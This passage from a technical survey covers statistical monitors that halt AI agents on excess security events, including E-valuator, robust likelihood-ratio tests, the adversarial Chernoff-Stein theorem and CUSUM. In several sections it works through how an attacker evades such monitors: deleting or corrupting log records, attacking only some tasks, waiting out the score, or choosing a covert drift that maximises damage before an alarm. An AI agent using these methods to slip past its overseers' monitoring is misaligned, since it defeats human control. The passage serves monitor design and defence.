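The running example takes the reference rate as given, but an operator often has to estimate it. Suppose an agent causes three events in 30 test tasks, and the operator sets the reference rate at 0.10. An agent with a true rate of 0.20 would produce three or fewer events in 12% of such tests. Since 0.20 is above 0.186, the monitor would eventually halt that agent even if its behaviour never changed. To be 95% confident that the reference rate was at least the agent's true rate, the operator would have to set it at about 0.24. The monitor would then have little chance of detecting an attack that kept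 the event rate below 0.24.

Sadhuka and colleagues designed E-valuator for cases where the distribution of normal behavior is unknown. It works with a verifier, a model that scores each step an agent takes, typically by estimating the probability that the run will succeed. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer, not that nobody is attacking the agent. If the agent leaks a password on the way to a correct answer, an alarm therefore counts as false. An alarm on a run that fails because the question was too hard counts as a detection.

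If the operator knew the distribution of verifier scores in successful and in unsuccessful runs, the fastest-growing valid score would be the ratio of the two densities, with the density for unsuccessful runs on top. A threshold of 1/alpha would then need no calibration data. In practice, E-valuator has to estimate the ratio. For each step, it trains a logistic regression to predict from the verifier's scores so far whether the run will succeed. If g is the predicted probability of success and π is the share of successful runs in the training data, Bayes' rule gives

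ratio = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

Suppose 60% of runs succeed and the predicted chance of success after the third step is 20%. The ratio is then 4 × 1.5 = 6, so the scores so far are about six times as likely in an unsuccessful run as in a successful one.

Errors in the estimate can make the ratio drift upwards during successful runs, and Ville's inequality then no longer applies. E-valuator therefore sets its threshold from a separate set of past successful runs. It records the peak ratio in each run and uses one of the highest peaks as the threshold. With 100 runs, a 5% false-alarm limit and 95% confidence, it uses the second-highest peak. This threshold is too low only if at most one of the 100 runs reaches a level that each had at least a 5% chance of reaching, and the probability of that is at most 3.7%. With the third-highest peak, this bound would be 11.8%, above the 5% that 95% confidence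 allows.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs, a new successful run triggers an alarm with probability at most α. This guarantee holds for any way of scoring the runs, even a badly estimated ratio, but it requires the calibration runs and the new run to be drawn independently from the same distribution of successful runs.

Someone who chooses the questions can break this requirement by asking more hard ones. Suppose 10% of the successful calibration runs came from hard questions, and the threshold flags 30% of successful runs on hard questions and 2% on easy ones. The overall false-alarm rate is then 4.8%. If hard questions account for half of the successful runs in use, the rate rises to 16%.

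Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets, three of mathematics problems and three of general or medical questions. They used two tool-using agents, Aviary and OctoTools, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4. E-valuator's measured false-alarm rate, averaged over 50 random splits of the data, stayed within its limit on all six datasets. They also applied a randomized version of Ville's threshold to the same estimated ratios. Its false-alarm rate exceeded its limit on four of the six, probably because of errors in the estimates.

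The table gives the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a false-alarm limit of 40%.

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Unsuccessful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Estimated ratio with Ville's threshold, randomized | 41% | 84% |
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Verifier score with a threshold from past successful runs | 12% | 36% |

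E-valuator detected the most failures among the methods that stayed within the 40% false-alarm limit. But that limit is loose, since it allows the monitor to stop two good runs in five. Even correct use of E-valuator can lower the agent's accuracy. On the MATH dataset, one setting reduced it from 57% to 49% while saving 16% of the agent's computation, measured in tokens (the units of text a model produces).

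Accurate verifier probabilities do not by themselves control the false-alarm rate. In an example by Sadhuka and colleagues, a verifier correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance. About 1% of all runs succeed, and about half of those are in the low-probability group. Halting every run with a success probability of 1% or less therefore halts about half of the runs that would have succeeded, rather than the 1% that the threshold might suggest.

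### Corrupted records

The monitor acts on recorded events, so a false record affects it the same way as a true one. If logging errors raise the probability of a recorded event from 0.10 to 0.12, the bound on the chance of an alarm rises from 5% to 11%, as in the calculation for hard tasks.

With richer data, one false record may be enough to cause a false alarm. Suppose the monitor multiplies likelihood ratios for continuous sensor readings. A single corrupted reading that is a thousand times as likely under the attack hypothesis as under the no-attack hypothesis could raise the score from 1 to 1,000 and halt the agent immediately. In 1965, the statistician Peter Huber proposed clipping each likelihood ratio between a floor and a ceiling, but his test gave no way to set a chosen false-alarm limit. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas,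 2024) adds one by turning Huber's test into a test supermartingale.

Their adversary sees all earlier data and can then shift the distribution of the next record by up to ε. This means that the probability of any outcome, or set of outcomes, changes by at most ε. The construction has three steps:

1. Clip the likelihood ratio between a floor c′ and a ceiling c″, which depend on ε.
2. Calculate the expected clipped ratio without corruption, and add (c″ − c′)ε. This is the most that a shift of ε can add to the expected value of a quantity between c′ and c″.
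3. Divide the clipped ratio by this total. The result has an expected value of at most 1, whatever the adversary does within the limit.

The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the false-alarm bound holds even if the adversary adapts the corruption to the score.

In the running example with ε = 0.02, the floor is about 0.80, the ceiling is about 2.49 and the divisor is 1.003. The multiplier is then 2.48 after a recorded event and 0.80 after a clean record. These average 1 when the probability of a recorded event is 0.12, so with only two possible outcomes, the method effectively raises the reference rate by ε.

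Allowing for corruption slows detection. The table applies the formulas of Saha and Ramdas to an attack with a true event rate of 0.30. The last two columns show the lowest possible average number of tasks before the score reaches 20. In the final column, the attacker also uses the permitted corruption to hide events.

| ε | Multiplier after an event | Multiplier after a clean record | Delay with truthful records | Delay with hidden events |
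|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.78 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.02 | 2.48 | 0.80 | 26 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 0.83 | 42 | 103 |

Detection becomes impossible at ε = 0.10, because corruption can make a normal agent's event rate of 0.10 and an attack's event rate of 0.30 both appear as 0.20 in the records.

Saha and Ramdas prove that, as ε shrinks to zero, the score's growth rate under attack approaches the relative entropy, the best possible rate without corruption. This result assumes the data under attack are independent draws from one distribution, so it covers a weaker adversary than their false-alarm bound does.

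The paper's abstract describes ε as the fraction of the data an adversary can corrupt, but the theorem limits the corruption of each record separately. Four false events in a log of 200 tasks amount to 2% of the records. The theorem applies if each record independently has a 2% chance of corruption, but it doesn't cover an adversary who writes all four false events at the start of the log. In that case the score reaches 2.48⁴, about 38, and the monitor halts the agent.

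### Provoked alarms

The 5% bound does not apply if a saboteur who wants the agent stopped can push the event probability above 0.10, which the saboteur in the earlier examples could not do. A saboteur who can cause events at will can trigger a false alarm with three in a row at the start of a run.

This alarm is statistically correct because the event rate exceeded 0.10. But the operator may still lose a sound agent at a moment an opponent chose.

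A stricter false-alarm bound gives little protection. Lowering alpha from 5% to 0.5% raises the threshold from 20 to 200, but the saboteur can still reach it with five events in a row, only two more than before. The higher threshold also makes the monitor slower to detect a real attack.

The score cannot show who caused the events. An agent under an attacker's control and a sound agent that an outsider keeps sabotaging can leave identical records, so an operator needs other evidence to distinguish them, such as where the agent's inputs came from. Halting the agent permanently after an alarm, as in the running example, also rewards a saboteur more than pausing it until someone has reviewed the case.

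## When detection power survives an adaptive attacker

If every attack has to change the data by at least a fixed amount on each task, a monitor can guarantee detection however the attacker adapts, even if the attacker sees the monitor's score and uses it to time every move. Brandão and colleagues prove this in their adversarial Chernoff-Stein theorem.

### The adversarial Chernoff-Stein theorem

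In the ordinary Chernoff-Stein lemma, a tester sees n independent observations and must decide which of two fixed distributions, normal or attack, produced them. If the tester keeps the probability of missing an attack below some small constant, the lowest achievable false-alarm probability shrinks roughly like e^(−nD). The error exponent D is the relative entropy of the attack distribution from the normal one.

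Brandão and colleagues replace the normal and attack distributions with closed, convex sets of distributions over finitely many outcomes. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, and a closed set contains its limit points. An adaptive adversary may pick any member of the relevant set in each round. The error exponent is the smallest relative entropy between a member of the attack set and a member of the normal set, provided this is finite. An adversary can limit the tester to this exponent by playing the closest pair in every round, and adapting to the history cannot lower it further.

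In the running example, the normal set contains every event probability from 0 to 0.10. Suppose every attack keeps the probability at 0.30 or more. The closest pair is then 0.10 and 0.30, so D is again 0.154 per task. Over 100 tasks, e^(−nD) is about two in ten million.

The test that achieves the exponent uses the likelihood ratio of the closest pair. In the running example, this ratio is the monitor's score. The proof uses one fact about each side.

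The ratio has an expected value of at most 1 under every normal distribution. In the closest pair, p* is the attack distribution and q* is the normal one. If another normal distribution q gave the ratio an expected value above 1, mixing a little of q into q* would produce a distribution closer to p*. The normal set is convex, so it would contain this mixture, which contradicts the choice of q* as the closest member. The product of the ratios is therefore a test supermartingale, and Markov's inequality limits false alarms whatever the adversary does.

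The logarithm of the ratio has an expected value of at least D under every attack distribution, so the log score rises on average by at least D per round. This follows from an inequality for convex sets that resembles Pythagoras's theorem: for every p in the attack set, the relative entropy of p from q* is at least that of p from p* plus that of p* from q*. Random fluctuations around the average grow only like the square root of the number of rounds, n, so after enough rounds nearly every attacked run has a log score close to nD or higher.

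For the running example, the second fact follows from arithmetic. If the event has probability q, the log score changes on average by q log 3 + (1 − q) log(7/9), or about 1.35q − 0.251. This is 0.154 at q = 0.30 and larger at any higher q.

### Detection in the running example

The drift also limits the delay. Subtract 0.154 from the log score for every task completed, and the remainder is never expected to fall during an attack. When the alarm comes, the log score is at most log 20 + log 3, about 4.09, because it was below log 20 one task earlier and a single event adds log 3. The average delay multiplied by 0.154 therefore cannot exceed 4.09, which gives

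average delay ≤ (log 20 + log 3)/0.154 ≈ 27 tasks.

This is the same bound of 27 quoted at the start for a steady attack, but it holds for any attacker who keeps the event probability at 0.30 or more, even one who reads the score before every task. Modak and colleagues prove the same bound for closest pairs in general.

No other monitor could detect the attack much sooner. In *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove that any test that has a false-alarm bound of alpha and is certain to detect an attack eventually needs at least log(1/alpha)/D observations on average. For the running example, this is the minimum of 19.5 tasks given earlier. Their proof covers only independent draws from one distribution, but the minimum applies here too because an adaptive attacker can hold the rate at a steady 0.30.

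An average can hide a long tail, so an operator may prefer to know the probability of an alarm within a given number of tasks. An extra event can only raise the score at every later task, so the attacker's best way to avoid an alarm is to stay at exactly 0.30 throughout. Every attacker in the class therefore has at least a 28% chance of triggering an alarm within 10 tasks, 62% within 20, 78% within 30 and 92% within 50.

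An ordinary test can keep its power too. The test that checks once, after 30 tasks, and requires seven events detects any such attacker with at least 84% probability.

The attacker's choice is this simple only because a task has two outcomes. With more than two, the most evasive choice may depend on the current score. Fauß, Poor and Zoubir (2018), in *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes*, study tests that are exactly optimal in the worst case and find that the worst-case distributions depend on the data so far. An attacker may therefore gain something by adapting in a run of limited length, even though the theorem shows that adapting cannot change the error exponent.

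### What a variable sample size gains

When the number of observations is fixed, lowering a test's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Brandão and colleagues also calculate the exponent for a test that balances the two errors, and again the adversary gains nothing by adapting. In the running example, both error probabilities of this balanced test fall only like e^(−0.034n).

A test that can stop early avoids this trade-off. Modak and colleagues prove that, among tests that almost always finish within n observations, one test can achieve the best exponents for both false alarms and misses. In the running example, false alarms then fall like e^(−0.154n) and misses like e^(−0.116n). The 0.116 is the relative entropy of the normal distribution from the attack distribution, the reverse of the direction that gives 0.154.

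A balanced fixed-length test needs about 68 more tasks to cut both error probabilities by another factor of ten. The sequential test needs on average about 15 more during an attack and about 20 more when the agent behaves normally. It uses fewer tasks because it stops early in clear cases and continues only in ambiguous ones.

The sequential test keeps two running log-likelihood ratios, one in favour of an attack and one in favour of normal behaviour, and stops when either reaches its threshold. The closest pair can depend on the direction of relative entropy, so the two ratios may use different pairs. In the running example, both use the same pair.

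Part of this gain comes from being allowed to clear the agent and stop watching. Clearing is safe in the model because an attack is either under way from the first observation or never happens. In practice, an attacker could behave well until the monitor had cleared the agent. The running monitor never clears an agent, but it still benefits from halting one as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

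Modak and colleagues also assume that all the distributions in both sets allow the same outcomes, which excludes event probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. The 27-task bound doesn't need this assumption, because the running score changes only by a factor of 3 or 7/9.

### Mixtures that hide an attack

Brandão and colleagues use a coin example to show why the sets must be convex. Suppose the adversary has two coins, one that lands heads with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3, and chooses which to toss each time. The tester has to distinguish these tosses from those of a fair coin. The adversary can pick one of the two coins with equal probability for each toss, without knowing the earlier results. The chance of heads is then ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 1/2, and the tosses are independent. The results therefore have exactly the same distribution as a fair coin's, and no test can tell the two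 apart, however many tosses it uses.

By contrast, when one set contains all chances of heads up to 1/3 and the other contains all chances from 2/3 up, both sets are convex and they do not overlap. Telling them apart is no harder than telling a steady 1/3 from a steady 2/3, even when the adversary adapts.

Detection power therefore depends on the distance between the convex hulls of the two sets, meaning the sets with all their mixtures added. Mixing causes the same problem on the normal side, as with the agent that has two legitimate modes. If it may enter maintenance mode at random on one task in three, its event rate is ⅔ × 0.10 + ⅓ × 0.40 = 0.20. An attack at a steady 0.20 produces an identical record, so an operator who accepts such switching cannot detect that attack from events alone.

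An attacker can also mix attacked and untouched tasks. Suppose the agent's own event rate is 0.05, below the reference rate of 0.10, and an attack raises it to 0.30 on the tasks it affects. Attacking a random fifth of the tasks then produces an overall rate of 0.10, as the earlier random mix of easy and hard tasks did. The resulting record can't be distinguished from an unattacked agent's record at the reference rate. A large effect on each attacked task therefore doesn't guarantee detection, because the attacker may leave most tasks alone.

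A minimum number of events per short block of tasks is enough, though. Each event raises the log score by the same amount relative to a clean task, wherever it falls in the block. If the attacker must cause at least three events on average in every block of ten tasks, given the history before the block, the log score is still expected to rise by at least 1.54 per block. Concentrating the events in a few tasks doesn't stop this upward drift, but it makes the bound on the delay looser.

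A tester who chooses the system's inputs can sometimes recover detection power that the outputs alone don't provide. In *Hypothesis Testing for Adversarial Channels*, Modak, Sangwan and colleagues (2023) study a tester who chooses a system's inputs while an adversary influences its outputs. In one of their examples, each input is one bit and each output is a pair of bits. Under the first hypothesis, the first output bit copies the input and the adversary chooses the second. Under the other hypothesis, the two output bits swap roles.

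If the adversary knows the input in advance, it can set its own bit to match, and the output is the same under both hypotheses. But if the tester draws each input at random, keeps it secret until the output arrives, and records it, the adversary has to guess. After ten inputs, its bits match all of them with probability 1/1,024, and otherwise the tester knows which hypothesis is true. The tester needs the record because without it, the adversary's random bits look just like the copied ones.

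With such secret inputs, detection is possible exactly when the convex hulls of the two sets of input-output rules do not overlap, even if the adversary sees all earlier inputs and outputs. An operator might apply this by mixing decoy tasks with known correct results into an agent's work. The decoys would help only if the attacker could not recognise them.

### Attacks close to the reference rate

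Disjoint sets can still lie very close together. The relevant measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. "The monitor raises an alarm" describes a set of possible records, so an attack can make an alarm more likely by at most the distance between the attacked record and a normal one. For every test with a false-alarm bound of alpha,

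detection power ≤ alpha + total variation distance.

The distance here is between distributions of the whole record, and it grows with the length of the run. The table applies the limit to 30 tasks with alpha = 0.05, comparing steady attacks with a normal rate of 0.10. The last column gives the highest power any 5% test can reach in those 30 tasks.

| Event rate under attack | Total variation distance | Limit on power | Highest achievable power |
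|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.07 | 12% | 7% |
| 0.15 | 0.33 | 38% | 22% |
| 0.20 | 0.57 | 62% | 48% |
| 0.30 | 0.85 | 90% | 88% |

As the attack rate falls toward 0.10, the power in both columns approaches 5%. So if the attack class contains every rate above 0.10, no monitor with a 5% false-alarm bound can guarantee more than 5% power in a run of any fixed length. The earlier monitor that halts 5% of agents at random would do as well in the worst case.

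*A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) examines when a useful test exists. Lucien Le Cam's classical answer, which Charles Kraft published in 1955, is that some test has power exceeding its false-alarm probability by more than ε exactly when the convex hulls of the two hypotheses' sets of distributions are more than ε apart. This holds if a single reference measure dominates every distribution in both sets, as it does for a fixed number of yes-or-no events.

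Without a common reference measure, the distance can overstate how well a test can detect an attack. Suppose a normal sensor always returns the same unknown number between 0 and 1, while a compromised one returns a fresh random number each time. The total variation distance for one reading is 1, the largest possible, yet no test on one reading does better than chance. Two readings are enough to tell the sensors apart, because only the compromised one gives two different numbers. Larsson and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases by adding further limit points to each hull before measuring the distance.

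In another of their examples, each outcome has a grade from 0 to 1, such as the severity of a violation. The normal set contains every distribution with a mean grade of at most 0.10, and the attack set contains every distribution with a mean of at least 0.30. For a single observation, the best test raises an alarm with probability equal to the grade, and its power exceeds its false-alarm probability by 0.20. The closest pair of distributions, one from each set, produces only grades of 0 and 1. Finer grading therefore cannot improve the worst case for a single observation, since the attacker can choose to cause only the most severe violations.

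Longer runs help against a small but steady shift. An attack at a steady 0.11 has a relative entropy D of only about 0.00054 per task, so by the result of Agrawal and colleagues, any 5% monitor that is certain to catch it needs at least 5,500 tasks on average. A monitor designed to catch every steady rate above 0.10, without being tuned to a particular one, can take longer. They prove that its average delay grows at least as fast as (1/D) log log(1/D), a little faster than 1/D, along some sequence of ever smaller shifts.

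An attacker who keeps shrinking the shift can limit detection power even over an infinite run. Suppose the attacker sets the event probability on task t to 0.10 + 0.05/t. The probability is always above the reference rate of 0.10, but the relative entropies sum to only about 0.021 over the whole run. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half that sum, or about 0.10. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm probability therefore has at most about a 15% chance of catching this attacker. The attack is also nearly harmless, since it adds less than one event on average over the first million tasks.

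### What could force a minimum footprint

The detection guarantee in the running example depends on the assumption that every attack keeps the event rate at 0.30 or more. This assumption sets a minimum footprint, the smallest change in the recorded data that any attack in the class must cause. An operator who relies on a minimum footprint needs a reason to believe that real attackers cannot go below it.

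Detection power may survive when the attacker's goal requires many violations in a short time. Suppose an attacker needs 21 security violations within the first 100 tasks and the monitor records every one. The 21st violation brings the score to at least 20 regardless of when the violations occur, so the monitor is certain to halt the agent by then. But an attacker who needs only one leaked password may cause a single event, which would raise the score from 1 to only 3. An attacker with no deadline can spread out even a large number of violations enough to keep the event rate below 0.10.

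An attacker may also have an incentive not to be too cautious, if attacks that are hard to notice achieve little. Yasodharan and Loiseau, in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, analyse detection as a game in which the attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. They prove that such games have equilibria in which the players may randomise, and study how fast classification errors shrink at equilibrium. An operator who derives a footprint this way has to know what the attacker values, because an attacker who places an unusually high value on staying hidden may choose a much smaller shift.

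Technical difficulty can have a similar effect. An attacker who doesn't know which malicious instruction will work may have to try many, and failed attempts can leave traces. An attacker who is more skilled, or who practises on a copy of the agent, leaves fewer traces.

All of these reasons concern the attacker's situation, and the monitor's design cannot make them true. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, describe a similar separation between assumptions and design in robust signal detection. The designer first specifies a set of feasible distributions, then builds the detector for the least favourable ones in that set. The resulting guarantee holds for every distribution in the set but does not extend beyond it. They say this approach tolerates uncertainty instead of reducing it, because the detector does not try to learn the true distribution from the data.

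Watching the agent cannot confirm the footprint either, because a quiet run could mean that there was no attack or that the attack was too small to notice.

If the assumption is wrong, detection can lose much of its power. In an endless run, the monitor in the running example is certain to catch an attacker who stays at 0.30 or above, but the chance that it ever raises an alarm against an attacker who stays at 0.15 is at most the 33% calculated earlier. A score built for 0.15 would make detection certain again, but the bound on the average delay would rise from 27 tasks to about 278.

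The footprint must also remain in the records. If an attack causes events at a rate of 0.30 but the attacker deletes half of them from the log, the monitor measures a rate of 0.15.

Past attacks are weak evidence that an attack must leave a minimum footprint, because those attackers may have had no reason to be careful. Tests in which the attacker tries to evade the monitor, such as Singh's live runs, are more informative. But those runs measure detection power against only one attack strategy, and an attacker with a different goal or more patience may leave a smaller footprint.

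## Detection delay and attackers who stay close to normal

So far, every attack in the running example began at the first task. An attacker may prefer to wait, because the monitor's score falls while the agent behaves normally. At a steady event rate of 0.10, the logarithm of the score falls by about 0.116 per task on average, so after 1,000 normal tasks it is about −116. An attack that then holds the rate at 0.30 raises the logarithm by 0.154 per task. The score takes about 780 tasks to reach 20, compared with 20 to 27 tasks if the attack begins at the start.

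Change detection is the branch of sequential analysis that deals with this problem. The data are normal until some unknown moment and follow a different distribution afterwards. The usual requirement on false alarms is that, if no change ever happens, the monitor must run for an average of at least gamma (γ) observations before it raises an alarm. This average is called the average time to false alarm, or the average run length. The best monitor that meets this requirement has the shortest worst-case delay. Gary Lorden defined that delay in 1971 as the average number of observations from the change to the alarm, for the least favourable time of the change and the least favourable data before it.

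A minimum average time to false alarm is a weaker guarantee than the 5% bound. For example, a rule that halts the agent immediately in half of all runs and after 2γ tasks in the other half meets the requirement, because its average is γ. The standard rules are also certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

### The CUSUM rule

E. S. Page proposed the best-known rule, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), in 1954. In the running example it works as follows:

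1. Start the score at 1.
2. Before each task, raise the score to 1 if it has fallen below 1.
3. After the task, multiply the score by 3 or 7/9, as before.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

After two clean tasks, the score is 0.78 instead of 0.60, because it resets to 1 before the second task. An event then raises it to 3, a clean task lowers it to 2.33, and another event raises it to 7. The resets make the score equal to the largest likelihood ratio over all possible starting times for the attack, so a long quiet period before the attack no longer delays an alarm.

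Lorden's main result is that, for large γ, the shortest possible worst-case delay is approximately

log γ / D,

where D is the relative entropy of the attack distribution from the normal one. CUSUM achieves this, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal when its threshold gives an average time to false alarm of γ.

Suppose the normal data are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and an attack moves the mean to 1. The relative entropy is then 1/2. With γ = 1,000,000, the delay is about 13.8/0.5, or 28 observations. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five observations to the delay. In the running example, the delay with γ = 1,000,000 is about 90 tasks for an attack at a rate of 0.30.

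### False alarms under dependent data

Lorden's formula assumes independent observations with a known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. The false-alarm half of the result survives without most of this. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define an e-detector as a nonnegative score M whose expected value, under every normal process and every stopping rule, is at most the expected number of observations so far:

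E[M at the stop] ≤ E[number of observations at the stop].

If the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches γ, the left side is at least γ at the alarm, so the average time to a false alarm is also at least γ.

One way to build an e-detector is to let a new gambler join the game with one unit of money before each task. Each gambler bets against normal behaviour, as the monitor did in Shafer's game. After n tasks the gamblers have brought in n units, and since none of their bets is favourable under the null hypothesis, their expected total is at most n. The total they hold is the Shiryaev–Roberts score, which the monitor updates by adding 1 and then multiplying by 3 or 7/9. The CUSUM score is the richest gambler's fortune, so it never exceeds the total and is also an e-detector.

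When both use a threshold of γ, the total triggers an alarm no later than CUSUM and has the same guarantee. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the total unless the operator knows the normal behaviour well enough to set a lower threshold for CUSUM.

Like the 5% bound, this guarantee holds for adaptively chosen data. A saboteur who cannot push any event probability above 0.10 cannot bring the average time to false alarm below γ. By Markov's inequality, the limit on the gamblers' expected total also keeps the chance of a false alarm within n tasks to at most n/γ. With a threshold of γ = 1,000, that chance is at most 5% over the first 50 tasks.

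Shin and colleagues tried the method on the points difference in each game the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team played from 2010 to 2018. They treated an average difference of −1 or less as normal and looked for a rise above +1. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points, not that games were independent or followed a common distribution. With a threshold of 1,000 games, which is more than ten regular seasons, the method raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

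An operator who doesn't know the distribution of normal data may only want to know whether it has changed. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the framework to this case, in which the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and come from the same class.

### What the delay formula assumes

Shin and colleagues allow an adversary who watches the data, decides when the change happens and chooses the later distribution based on the earlier data. Their false-alarm guarantee needs no assumption about this adversary because it concerns only runs without a change. For the delay, they assume the data after the change are independent of the earlier data and stationary, meaning their joint distribution does not shift over time.

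An attacker who adapts only the starting time cannot increase Lorden's worst-case delay, which already covers every starting time and every history before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is any history that leaves the score at 1 or below, and the delay is then the same as for an attack that starts on the first task.

The real restriction concerns what the attacker does after starting. If the observations under attack are independent draws from one distribution, the average delay of CUSUM with a threshold of γ is at most

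log γ / D + V/D² + 1,

where D is now the average rise in the log score per observation and V is the variance of that rise. In the running example with γ = 1,000, this gives 62 tasks for a steady attack at 0.30.

If an attacker varies the rate but never lets it fall below 0.30, the drift argument from the previous section bounds the average delay. The CUSUM score is always at least as large as the likelihood ratio since the attack began, so the average delay is at most (log 1,000 + log 3)/0.154, or about 52 tasks.

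An operator who doesn't know the attack rate can average several e-detectors, each with a bet chosen for a different rate, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. The average of ten e-detectors reaches γ no later than the first of them reaches 10γ. Against an attack at rate 0.30, this adds (log 10)/0.154, or about 15 tasks, to the delay bound for the e-detector with the bet for that rate.

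The method can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, but Shin and colleagues point out that the gamblers' starting sums must then add up to at most 1. In the running example, the gambler who joins at task j could start with 1/(j(j + 1)). If an attack at 0.30 begins after 1,000 normal tasks, the newest gambler starts with about a millionth of a unit and must turn it into 20, which takes at most 117 tasks on average, far fewer than the original score's 780. But the delay now grows with the logarithm of the attack's starting time, so an attacker can make it as long as they like by waiting.

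### An attacker who knows gamma

In Lorden's formula, the delay is inversely proportional to the relative entropy, which is μ²/2 for a Gaussian with unit variance and a mean shift of μ. Halving the shift therefore quadruples the delay. The formula assumes the shift stays fixed as γ grows, but an attacker who knows γ can choose a shift that depends on it.

With γ = 1,000,000 and a shift of 0.001, the formula gives a delay of 27.6 million observations. This cannot be right, because a monitor that ignores the data and raises an alarm at observation 1,000,000 meets the false-alarm requirement and never has a longer delay than that. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) analyze this case in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. They call an adversary covert if the best possible worst-case delay grows in proportion to γ, which means that detecting the attack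 takes about as long as a false alarm would.

The deciding quantity is γ times the relative entropy of the normal distribution from the attack distribution, which measures the evidence that would build up over the average time to false alarm. If this product grows without limit, the delay becomes a vanishing fraction of γ. In the two models that Ramtin and colleagues analyse, the attacker is covert when the product settles at a finite value:

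- In the Gaussian model, the attack changes the mean from 0 to μ and the variance from 1 to 1 + σ². The attacker is covert if γ(μ²/2 + σ⁴/4) converges to a finite limit, which may be zero. Setting both μ and σ² to 1/√γ, or to any faster-shrinking power of γ, is enough.
- In the exponential model, which often describes waiting times, the attack changes the rate from λ to λ′. The attacker is covert if √γ × |1 − λ′/λ| converges to a finite limit.

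When the limit is zero, the delay approaches γ, so the attack makes the alarm sound earlier by only a negligible fraction of γ. With γ = 1,000,000, a covert change in the exponential model is on the order of one part in a thousand. For example, an attacker could lengthen an average response time from 10 seconds to 10.01 seconds.

The continuous-time version gives exact numbers. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, model the data as Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over each unit of time is Gaussian with variance 1. The attack adds a drift of μ per unit of time. If CUSUM raises its alarm when the logarithm of the score reaches h, then

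average time to false alarm = (2/μ²)(eʰ − h − 1),

average delay = (2/μ²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1).

The table applies these formulas with an average time to false alarm of 1,000,000. Each row assumes that the drift is known and that the monitor uses the best threshold for it.

| Drift | Score that triggers the alarm | Average delay | Drift × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,014 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 5,010 | 1,504 | 150 |
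| 0.01 | 55 | 60,500 | 605 |
| 0.0033 | 8.6 | 233,000 | 768 |
| 0.001 | 2.4 | 564,000 | 564 |
| 0.0001 | 1.1 | 937,000 | 94 |

As the drift shrinks, each observation provides less evidence, and the monitor has to lower its threshold to react at all. At a drift of 0.001, it raises an alarm when the data are 2.4 times as likely under attack as under normal behaviour. Random fluctuations produce a ratio that high about once every million units of time, and an attack takes more than half that long to produce it.

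### Stealth and damage

Hiding helps an attacker only if the hidden attack still does damage. Ramtin and colleagues therefore measure damage in the continuous-time model as the drift multiplied by the average delay, which is the total displacement the attacker causes before the alarm. The last column of the table shows that damage peaks at 768, when the drift is 0.0033. This is 32 times the damage of 24 done by an attacker who uses a large drift.

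The damage peaks because the delay has a ceiling. When the drift is well above 1/√γ, the delay grows roughly as the inverse square of the drift, so a weaker attack does more total damage. Well below 1/√γ, the delay is close to γ and cannot grow much further, so weakening the attack only reduces the damage. The most damaging drift is therefore of order 1/√γ. From the formulas, it is about 3.3/√γ and does about 0.77√γ of damage.

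An operator can reduce this damage only by accepting more false alarms. Cutting the peak from 768 to 77 requires lowering the average time to false alarm from 1,000,000 to 10,000, which makes false alarms a hundred times as frequent.

Keeping γ secret does not help much either. If the true value is 1 million and the attacker guesses 100 million, they choose a drift of 0.00033 and do damage of 268. If they guess 10,000, they choose a drift of 0.033 and do damage of 322. Both guesses are off by a factor of 100, but each still lets the attacker do more than a third of the peak damage.

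The same scaling applies to yes-or-no events. In the running example with γ = 1,000,000 tasks, the most damaging steady attack raises the event rate from 0.10 to about 0.101. It lasts about 233,000 tasks on average and causes about 230 excess events, compared with about 18 for an attack that raises the rate to 0.30.

Whether an attacker gains by staying close to normal depends on how damage grows with the size of the shift. In their discrete-time paper, Ramtin and colleagues define damage more generally as the delay multiplied by an increasing function of the relative entropy. If that function raises the relative entropy to a power ρ between 0 and 1, the damage peaks at the edge of covertness and is of order γ^(1−ρ). Setting ρ = 1/2 makes the damage at each step proportional to the shift, as in the table.

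At ρ = 1, harm grows with the square of the drift, and the conclusion reverses, with the larger drift doing more harm before detection. The total harm, which is the squared drift multiplied by the delay, is 24 for a drift of 1 and 0.56 for a drift of 0.001. An attacker who needs large individual errors, such as one big fraudulent payment, may therefore do better with a conspicuous attack, while one who skims a little from every payment has reason to stay hidden.

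*Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* treats this trade-off as a zero-sum game. Several players coordinate their choices through a shared public signal, and an adversary who has compromised the signal tries to reduce their utility before they notice the attack. The paper defines a class of attacks that best balance impact and detectability for the adversary, and finds that a generalised CUSUM rule is asymptotically optimal for detecting them.

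### The square-root law

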